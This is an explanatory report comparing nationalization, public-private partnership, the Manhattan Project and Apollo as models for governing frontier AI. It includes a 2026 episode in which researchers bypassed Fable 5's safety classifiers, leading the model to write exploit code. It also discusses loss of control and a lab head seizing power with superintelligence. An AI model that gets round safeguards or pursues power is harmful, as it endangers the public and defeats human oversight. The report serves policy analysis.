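# Nationalization or Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI: The Manhattan Project and Apollo as Models

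## What nationalization and partnership mean for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, private companies do that work, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work.

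Proposals to give the state a larger part in frontier AI follow two patterns. In a government-led project, the state sets the goals, the budget and the main decisions, whoever does the work. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. In a public-private partnership, the state and companies divide the tasks, costs, risks and rights of one project through a contract or a joint body. Nationalization is a narrower idea, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, with or without the owners' consent. A government-led project doesn't require nationalization if the state hires private firms.

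Governments care about frontier AI partly because it can already be used to attack computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Governments want this capability and fear its use by adversaries. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Biological weapons are another worry. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn that freely downloadable models could help malicious people make such weapons, and that defending against them looks much harder than building them. Armed forces also want the best models for planning and intelligence, and in early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic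 over the company's refusal to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The last worry is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider this the default result of building superintelligence soon, though many AI researchers disagree.

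Each worry requires a different power. A state that fears theft by foreign spies needs a say over how a company guards its models, and a military customer needs assured access to them. Neither power does much about loss of control, which could begin inside the company during training, before anyone outside has used the model.

### One model, three tasks

Development is research and training. Engineers train a very large program on text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips, until its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) produce useful answers. Production is building the computing capacity and running the model at scale. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so the expense is in the data centers that handle users' requests. Maintenance is securing, monitoring, correcting and finally retiring the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026,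 shows how the three overlap.

Anthropic trained the model and told the public little about how it did so. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders became involved near the end of development. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

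Production began on June 9, when Anthropic released the model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. Fable 5 went to everyone else, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. An older model answered the blocked requests. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers blocked requests in less than 5% of sessions. Other companies also took part in production. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Fable 5 for its customers on the day of release, and Google and Microsoft offered it on their clouds too.

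Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of the researchers' report, Anthropic received an order under export control law at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both forms of the model for all customers.

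Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

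Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the flaw as minor. The company found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The Cairo Review describes the full facts as classified or disputed. Researchers at Amazon, a partner that sells the model through its cloud, found the flaw, the government forced the shutdown, and Anthropic fixed the flaw.

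Maintenance also continues after the repair. In the safety report for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The developer also has to guard the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates how far companies can get on private money, using a scale of security levels from RAND, a policy research institute. They could reach level 3, which is enough against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year, and level 4, which is enough against highly sophisticated ones, in two to three years. Level 5 generally takes years of investment and the government's help. Of the three tasks, maintenance is therefore the one for which even a company that doesn't want a partner may eventually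 need the state.

### Ownership and control

Arguments about nationalization tend to treat a lab as a single thing that someone either has or lacks. The Cairo Review breaks the question into custody of the models, authority over release, access and final decision rights, and places formal seizure at the far end of a long range of measures. At least six rights can sit in different hands:

- Owning shares brings a claim on profits and, if the shares carry votes, a voice in choosing the board.
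- Holding the weights makes it possible to run the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. A customer who sends requests over the internet never gets this.
- Approving training means deciding whether a company may start building a more powerful model at all. Of the six, this right acts earliest.
- Approving release means deciding who may use a finished model, and when. Anthropic, while objecting to the June order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute lays down a fair and transparent process.
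- First call on computing capacity settles whose work runs when chips are short. A state with this right can speed up one project and starve another without touching the ownership of either.
- Switching a model off means withdrawing it from service after release. It cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

Five arrangements divide these rights differently. A regulated private company builds what it likes within the law. A defense contractor also sells to the armed forces, under contracts that give the state particular rights over what it buys. In a joint venture, the state and one or more companies set up a shared body. The state owns a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, but a private company or university runs it under contract, as at most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. A state agency employs the researchers itself. The table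 shows who would most likely hold each right if the United States applied these arrangements to frontier AI, though a contract or statute could change any entry.

| Arrangement | Shares or assets | Weights | Approves training | Approves release | First call on computing | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private company | Investors | Company | Company | Company, within the law | Company | Company, or state by legal order |
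| Defense contractor | Investors | Company, with copies on state networks | Company, or state for models it orders | State for military versions | State for priority orders | State on its own networks |
| Joint venture | Both | Joint body | Joint board | Joint board | As agreed | Joint board |
| GOCO laboratory | State | State | State, on the contractor's advice | State | State | State |
| State agency | State | State | State | State | State | State |

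The bottom two rows look nearly identical, but the table doesn't show who employs the people who understand the model. In a GOCO laboratory, they work for the contractor and can stay with it when the contract ends. Until then, the state has to rely on their advice.

The joint venture row is the hardest to fill in because so much depends on the terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international partnership led by the United States and joined by its allies. In the plan's fourth phase, private developers would join the partnership and stop building frontier models on their own. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. A company outside the partnership would keep its shares, its weights and its legal right to train, but it would have little hardware to train on, so the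 partnership's priority access to chips would by itself have most of the effect of a takeover.

Fable 5 is the clearest example so far of government control without ownership. The US government held no shares in Anthropic, had not trained the model and did not run the data centers. Yet the day it sent a single letter imposing export controls, the model went offline for users worldwide. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

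That control was limited, however. Officials could stop the model, but they could not have written the new classifier without Anthropic. The order also reached much further than its wording because the company could not tell one nationality from another. Other parties had power over the outcome too. The Cairo Review notes that Amazon, which hosted the model, reportedly raised the alarm with officials, and suggests that cloud providers may come to control releases alongside governments and AI developers. Some writers use the term "soft nationalization" for a state acquiring such powers one at a time while the companies stay in private hands.

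The government can also easily own part of a company without gaining much control over it. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give the government 5% of their equity. A 5% shareholder shares in the profits but can be outvoted on every decision. The government already has a larger stake in the chipmaker Intel, and the terms announced in August 2025 gave it no board seat. Neither kind of stake would let an official delay a training run or inspect a model's weights.

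A government that nationalizes an AI lab may gain less than it expected. If officials cannot judge what a training run is doing, they will tend to approve whatever the engineers recommend, and the engineers can resign. Beijing has far stronger means of compelling companies than Washington does, but The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese lab could still fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to the state's computers. Beijing therefore has reason to steer its labs through licenses, purchasing and computing capacity without taking ownership of them.

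Ownership still matters. Contracts and statutes divide the rights that their drafters thought of, and the owner decides everything else. That may be a lot for frontier AI, because even its developers cannot fully predict what it will be able to do next. A government that relies on an export order has to find a legal basis for acting on each new problem, while one that owns the laboratory can give an instruction, provided it has people who know which instruction to give.

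### The Commission's recommendation of November 2024

The comparison with the Manhattan Project entered official US policy debate on November 19, 2024, through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers must fill first. Neither step requires the state to own anything, so although the program is named after a government-led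 project, it is close to the defense contractor row of the table. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the Commission called public-private partnerships key to reaching AGI but offered no specific investment strategy. The recommendation also does not mention who would hold the weights or decide on release.

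## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo divided the work

The Commission's recommendation includes multiyear contracts for private firms, which makes it closer to the real Manhattan Project than its name might suggest. The US Army commanded the project and the state owned the main plants, but companies and universities employed most of the people. Apollo also depended on contractors, whose staff outnumbered NASA's by about eleven to one. The two projects differed more in how much of the engineering the government did itself, and in what the state still had to look after once the goal was reached, than in their reliance on contractors.

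### The Army takes command

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. For more than two years the government mostly paid for research, much of it at universities. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), the Department of Energy's short official history, the Army Corps of Engineers took over process development, engineering design, procurement and site selection in mid-1942, with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. The civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development, which had led the work until then, kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

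This arrangement went badly at first. Colonel James Marshall, the first Army officer in charge, knew nothing of nuclear physics and moved cautiously. He put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and no one had the authority to settle such disputes. In September 1942 the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had directed the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. A Military Policy Committee, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the civilian research office, gave the scientists a way to reach the people making decisions.

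A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that engineers would have to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which they would have to make in a nuclear reactor. Nobody knew which fuel would be ready in time. In November 1942 the committee canceled one separation method, the centrifuge, and continued with three other routes at once, two for uranium and one for plutonium. Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on December 28.

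### Who ran the laboratory and the plants

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The Army owned and guarded the site, the University of California ran the laboratory under contract, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the research. The university continued to run the laboratory after the war, under contract to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, according to the title page of Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History*.

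Industry made the fuel. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium with powerful magnets. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed the method at Berkeley, but his laboratory now played a supporting role, supplying data. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, the engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built the plant, Tennessee Eastman agreed to operate it, and Westinghouse, Allis-Chalmers, Chapman Valve and General Electric supplied equipment. In January 1943 Groves stunned these contractors by insisting that the first 96 separation tanks be running by July 1.

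The K-25 plant, also at Oak Ridge, separated uranium by pumping a corrosive gas through porous barriers. M. W. Kellogg designed it, J. A. Jones built it, Chrysler made the tanks that held the gas, and Union Carbide operated it. Kellogg's contract of December 1942 did not require the company to guarantee that the plant would work. Neither side could define the job yet, so they left the financial terms until April 1944, when they signed a cost-plus contract under which Kellogg received $2.5 million. In a cost-plus contract, the state repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the state bears the risk of overruns.

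Companies could also refuse, even in wartime. Ingersoll Rand gave up on K-25's main pumps in early 1943. Two other manufacturers turned the job down as impossible before Allis-Chalmers agreed to build a new factory for pumps whose design was still unfinished.

### DuPont's one-dollar contract

Groves wanted DuPont, a chemical company that designed, built and ran its own factories, for the plutonium work. DuPont hesitated, and its engineers spent a week reviewing the research. They concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a page of Department of Energy history. The company accepted after Groves assured its president that Roosevelt considered the work of the utmost importance to the war.

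DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders feared new accusations of profiteering. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 public account of the project, describes the other terms. The government paid all costs, including an allowance for administration, and DuPont had to return whatever it did not spend of that allowance. The company received no patent rights, but in exchange it asked for the greatest possible protection against losses, because the field was new and its hazards unpredictable. That protection was probably worth far more to DuPont than an ordinary fee, since a serious accident at one of the first large reactors could have ruined it.

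DuPont also insisted on complete control. Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had developed the reactor and expected to take it further themselves, and they were disappointed when Groves gave construction and operation to a company. Under the new division, the laboratory did the basic research, proposed the essential parts of the process and answered DuPont's questions. DuPont engineered, designed, built and operated the full-scale plant at Hanford, in Washington State. It also built a small pilot plant at Oak Ridge, but the university operated it, with technical staff on loan from DuPont who would later work at Hanford.

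The choice of coolant shows how DuPont and the University of Chicago divided a decision. In November 1942 the Chicago laboratory favored helium, while a group there under the physicist Eugene Wigner was working on a water-cooled design. DuPont first accepted helium, then chose water after further study, partly because high-pressure helium could leak and carry out radioactive material, and partly because large blowers were hard to get quickly. DuPont made the decision, but both designs came from the university. The Hanford contract describes the same sequence for equipment in general, with DuPont recommending it, the University of Chicago concurring and the government accepting.

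The engineers had very little data to work from. The Smyth Report notes that the only working pile ran at 0.2 kilowatts, while a plant making one gram of plutonium a day would release 500 to 1,500 kilowatts. The chemists had to base their plans for a plutonium separation plant on experiments with half a milligram of the element. Hanford's designers couldn't wait for the pilot plant's results, so mistakes that a pilot plant would normally catch might have turned up in the full-scale reactors.

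Groves did not try to settle such questions himself. He decided which methods to fund, how fast to go, which firm would do each job and who got scarce materials. With good advisers, an officer without training in physics could make those decisions. Those decisions were enough to keep the project under government direction.

### Money, staff and secrecy

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into production. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down $1.89 billion of spending through the end of 1945. The production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford cost $1.19 billion and $390 million, or 84% of the total between them. Los Alamos cost $74 million and other research and development cost $70 million, together less than 8%.

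Staffing followed the same pattern. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found in a formerly secret personnel report that the project's contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944, and that the Los Alamos operations accounted for a couple of thousand at most. Monthly turnover among construction workers averaged 20% at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge, so the project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that building the wartime bombs took around 485,000 people, though some may appear in the records more than once.

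Many of these workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Congress knew little more. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, Stine (2009) writes that the secretary of war discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check while they "remained completely in the dark" about the details.

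Gosling calls this secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. The project was first estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but by the end of 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion. With an open budget, its leaders would have had to defend that growth in public before anyone could show that the bomb worked. But the secrecy worked poorly against the country's next rival, the Soviet Union, which had known about the project since 1942.

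### From the Army to a civilian commission

The war ended before anyone had decided who should control atomic energy in peacetime, and Groves stayed in command for another sixteen months. The first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, would have given the armed forces a strong presence on a nine-member commission and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. Many of the project's scientists objected. They had accepted military control of research during the war but now wanted to exchange findings freely again. President Harry Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

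A rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed on August 1. It transferred authority to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians, with a committee to keep it in touch with the armed forces. Groves had opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the military to keep custody of atomic weapons. The commission took over on January 1, 1947.

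This transfer of decision rights took place inside the government and did not open the field to private business. The Act preserved the state's monopoly and made the commission the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. A company could work on atomic energy as the commission's contractor, but it could not own a power reactor or reactor fuel.

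Congress loosened that rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors under a license from the commission. Only the government could own the fuel until 1964, when another law allowed private ownership. Weapons remained a state monopoly throughout. The commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Congress ended that overlap in 1974 by giving the licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The research programs and the old Manhattan Project sites went to a new energy agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy.

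Contractors kept running the sites through these changes, but the government could not always keep the contractor it wanted. DuPont had said from the start that it would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford and set October 31, 1946, as its last day. Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and the secretary of war pleaded with the company's president, who declined. General Electric took over the plant.

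Under the GOCO arrangement, the government kept the reactors, the land and the patents when DuPont left Hanford, so another company could take over without buying anything or negotiating for a license. But owning the site gave the government no control over DuPont's managers and engineers.

DuPont returned in 1950, when the commission wanted new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. It again demanded full responsibility for design, construction and initial operation, and it wanted a letter from Truman confirming that national security required the project. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the new contract carried another one-dollar fee and the government had only just paid the dollar it owed for Hanford. The Savannah River fee was a dollar a year, according to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, and DuPont ran the site on those terms until April 1989.

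The United States still maintains its nuclear arsenal this way. The University of California alone ran Los Alamos until 2006, and a partnership that includes the university runs it now. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, owns the Y-12 complex, and Consolidated Nuclear Security operates it. Honeywell operates the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts. A contract that covered Y-12 and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, made the contractor responsible for "the intellectual leadership and management expertise" needed to run and staff both, according to the government's description reproduced in HigherGov's *DENA0001942*. The contractors therefore supply much of the judgment as well as the labor. Private firms have held that role for eighty years but have never owned the weapons.

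### Apollo: a civilian agency and its contractors

Apollo was a public, civilian program. NASA was less than three years old when the Soviet Union put the first human into space in April 1961. The next month, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon by the end of the decade, and Congress agreed to fund the effort. Apollo's funding rose from $1 million in fiscal year 1961 to $160 million in 1962 and $617 million in 1963, according to the funding table in Apollo Explorer's copy of *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history.

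NASA spent 80 to 90 percent of its budget in the 1960s on contracts, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. The number of contractor employees on the program grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Apollo11Space's *Apollo Program and Private Companies* puts NASA's own staff in the mid-1960s at 33,200.

Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. A division of North American supplied the main engines, and IBM built the unit that guided the rocket. North American also built the command and service modules, which carried the crew to lunar orbit and back, and Grumman built the lunar module, which landed on the Moon. *The Program Management Concept* notes that the Saturn prime contractors had more than 250 subcontractors. NASA handled nearly 300,000 procurement actions in 1965, up from about 44,000 in 1960. Stine puts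 the largest costs at $6.4 billion for the Saturn V, $3.7 billion for the command and service modules and $2.2 billion for the lunar module.

NASA also kept a large engineering staff. A study plan in *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of space policy documents, shows that around 1960 its managers were already studying how contracting should fit with the need for in-house engineering skill. They were combining two military traditions. The Air Force relied heavily on contractors for both design and production, while the Army had its own arsenals, where government employees designed and built weapons. Wernher von Braun's rocket team, which NASA had taken over from the Army, worked in the arsenal style. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the team itself built the first two flight versions of the Saturn V's first stage before Boeing took over production.

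This was a hard adjustment for people who liked to build things. *The NASA Family* describes how engineers at the newer centers had to accept that their main job was now managing contractors, and how those at the spacecraft center in Houston tried to preserve hands-on work. That experience was useful even when contractors built the hardware. An engineer who has designed a rocket stage can tell whether a contractor's explanation for a delay makes sense, and can reject a poor design before anyone builds it. Groves had relied on advisers for these technical judgments.

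NASA's main spacecraft contracts were cost-plus, like those of the Manhattan Project, and for much the same reason. No company could quote a sensible price for a lunar lander that nobody had designed. Unlike DuPont, the aerospace companies expected a profit. NASA at first paid fixed fees on top of costs, so a contractor earned the same whether it finished early or late. In the mid-1960s it converted the largest contracts to incentive fees, which rose or fell with cost, schedule and performance. The state still bore most of the risk of an overrun. (NASA later used fixed-price contracts for commercial cargo flights to the International Space Station.)

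### The fire of 1967

On January 27, 1967, astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a command module fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained a lot of flammable material and was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. The fire, probably started by an electrical fault, spread within seconds. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure inside held it shut.

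North American had built the spacecraft, but NASA had approved the design, the oxygen and the test procedure. The official review board found failings in design, workmanship and quality control, and criticized both organizations. During public hearings, Congress learned that Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo for NASA, had sent North American a harsh review of its management in late 1965. NASA had therefore known for more than a year before the fire that the contractor was struggling. Its engineers could see problems inside a company, but that did not guarantee that anyone would stop the work.

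NASA and North American spent more than twenty months on repairs before astronauts flew an Apollo spacecraft. They fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen while the spacecraft was on the pad. Both organizations replaced the managers responsible for the spacecraft. NASA also hired Boeing to help check that parts from different contractors worked together. Although NASA owned the designs and paid every bill, it had come to depend on North American and kept it as the builder, because starting again with another company would almost certainly have meant missing the deadline.

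### The end of production

Apollo's budget began to shrink well before the first landing. President Lyndon Johnson's economic advisers were worried about inflation from the Vietnam War and new social programs, and in 1965 they persuaded him to contain spending on space. NASA's history *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* dates the start of the decline to fiscal year 1966, the year the agency spent the most that decade. In August 1968, eleven months before Apollo 11 reached the Moon, NASA decided to build no Saturn Vs beyond the fifteen it had already ordered.

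In 1970 NASA canceled three planned landings. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and NASA wrote in its budget proposal the following year that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* NASA used some of the leftover hardware for the Skylab space station and a joint flight with the Soviet Union in 1975. Parts of the unused Saturn Vs went on display.

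The government could end Apollo and close most of its production lines because a Moon landing leaves little behind that anyone has to control. The Manhattan Project's bombs, reactors and plutonium still needed guards and repairs after the project had met its goal, so its plants and laboratories passed from one agency to the next.

### The two projects side by side

The costs in the table are in the dollars of the time unless it states otherwise.

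| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build an atomic bomb | Land people on the Moon and return them safely |
| End date | January 1, 1947, when the Army handed over | December 1972, the last landing |
| Customer | The government | The government |
| Cumulative cost | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) |
| Peak-year cost | $939 million (1944) | $3.0 billion (fiscal 1966) |
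| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak-year share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Openness | Secret, with Congress largely uninformed | Public budgets, hearings and broadcasts |
| Development | Universities and companies under contract; the Army chose which methods to fund | NASA's engineers and contractors together |
| Production | Companies, mainly in state-owned plants | Companies, under NASA's technical direction |
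| Maintenance | The Army, then civilian agencies, through contractors | NASA and contractors during missions; little afterward |

Most of these figures come from Stine's Congressional Research Service report, but its date for the Manhattan Project's peak spending, 1946, needs correcting. Monthly figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, put spending at $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. Brookings also treats 1944 as the peak. The report's own percentages fit 1944, when $939 million was about 1% of all federal spending, so the 1946 date is probably a slip.

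The conversions into modern money are less reliable than the original sums. Brookings converts $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, while Stine converts a larger sum, $2.2 billion, to about the same amount in 2008 dollars, even though prices rose in between. For Apollo, The Planetary Society gives $338 billion, but it counts a wider lunar program and uses more recent dollars. Comparing shares of GDP avoids most of these problems and shows that the two projects were equally large in their peak years, although Apollo took more than twice the share of federal spending because the wartime budget was so big.

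Stine wrote the comparison because some policymakers wanted a similar effort for energy, and her conclusion was cautious. Each project had a single, concrete goal, and the government would use the result itself. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private buyers would decide whether its products succeeded. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 256 to 172 against an amendment to create a "New Manhattan Project" for energy independence.

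## The case for a project led by the government

People who want a government project for frontier AI disagree about its purpose. Some expect superintelligence to work like a weapon and want something close to the Manhattan Project. Others expect AGI to work more like electricity, useful nearly everywhere, and prefer Apollo, with its open budgets and civilian managers. Several writers on the American left want the state to take the AI companies from their owners, mainly because they don't trust those owners with so much power.

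### Aschenbrenner's wartime project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published the best-known wartime version of this case in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He mainly forecasts that officials will step in once they see that superintelligence is close, whether or not the AI industry in San Francisco approves. But he also thinks they would be right to step in, although he says he would almost never support heavy government involvement in other technology.

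Most of Aschenbrenner's reasons depend on the military value of superintelligence. He expects it to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, which would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months could then decide a war. The project would first have to defend against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. He grants that superintelligence would also have civilian uses, but so did nuclear technology. If he is right, whoever controls the best model will have the strongest military in the world. If AI instead gives armies a more ordinary advantage, which rivals can match within a few years, his case for a single national project is much weaker.

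A spy could copy the weights of a superintelligent model. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal the weights and the algorithmic advances behind them from the labs, and he doubts that the labs are on course to keep out even North Korea. Once stealing the weights became the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a private company probably couldn't protect them. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and they would have to work in rooms built for handling state secrets and have less freedom to quit. The data centers would need physical protection against sabotage or attack.

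He writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to require a government project, but his premise doesn't support that much. If companies can't stop foreign spies, the state has to help guard the labs, but the companies could still decide what to train and release. He needs the rest of his argument to justify a government project.

Another part of the case concerns who would control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that the head of a private lab could use it to overthrow the US government, without needing the staff's cooperation because AI would already be doing most of their work. The government could also abuse superintelligence, but he points out that the US military already has the weapons to seize power. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it, and nobody gives companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.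 The labs' special governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. But a general's refusal restrains the government only while it needs generals, so superintelligence could weaken the old restraints on the state just as it could free a chief executive from depending on employees.

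His remaining premises concern safety. Aschenbrenner expects a period of about a year in which AI systems do most AI research and the situation changes every week. He thinks regulators who write standards and wait for evaluations would be too slow for this. In his example, a model's alignment tests come back ambiguous, and the people in charge are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they receive an intelligence report indicating that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone has to decide quickly, on poor evidence, and he wants that person to belong to a chain of command that takes such decisions as seriously as a war. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would make them competently.

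Slowing down also requires a lead. Suppose the best American labs are a year ahead of China but only two months ahead of one another. A lab that pauses for three months to study a worrying result falls behind its American rivals, even though the country as a whole has time to spare. If the labs merge, the combined project can spend part of the year on safety, which Aschenbrenner calls spending "some of our lead". This works only if the weights are secure, since a successful theft would wipe out the lead. A merger also gives the government only the option of slowing down, and officials who want to stay as far ahead of China as possible may never use it.

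#### Who would do the work

Despite the wartime language, Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the army to seize the labs. He compares the likely relationship to the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He sketches a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, set up through defense contracts or something similar. The labs would join it "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. He considers literal nationalization possible but less likely.

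Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a merged team of a few hundred researchers would handle development at a secure site. Cloud companies would presumably handle much of production, building a trillion-dollar computing cluster with money from Congress. The government would have its largest role in maintenance. Intelligence agencies would help guard the weights, and a government chain of command would decide whether a model was too dangerous to develop further. Aschenbrenner leaves the details, including who would own the weights and who would employ the researchers, for "another day".

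Private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so he calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. He rejects the Manhattan Project's secrecy toward Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Civilian uses would return to companies once the initial danger had passed. His precedent is Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

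Aschenbrenner also wants to include allies in the project. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including undemocratic ones, would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses, and the United States would enforce these terms if necessary.

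#### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as an AI that could hack critical systems by itself. He expected officials to ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

The U.S.-China Commission brought the question to Congress early, with its recommendation of November 2024. The demonstrations came roughly on time, in June 2026, with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. By then, company leaders had begun to discuss a takeover in public. Altman said in March that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to a post by the Slashdot user destinyland, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, warned in June that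 momentum was with those who wanted to nationalize the labs, Fortune (2026) reported. He said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

Officials were moving in the same direction. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets the president direct and prioritize private production for national defense. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quoted a BBC report that President Trump planned to discuss government stakes in AI companies.

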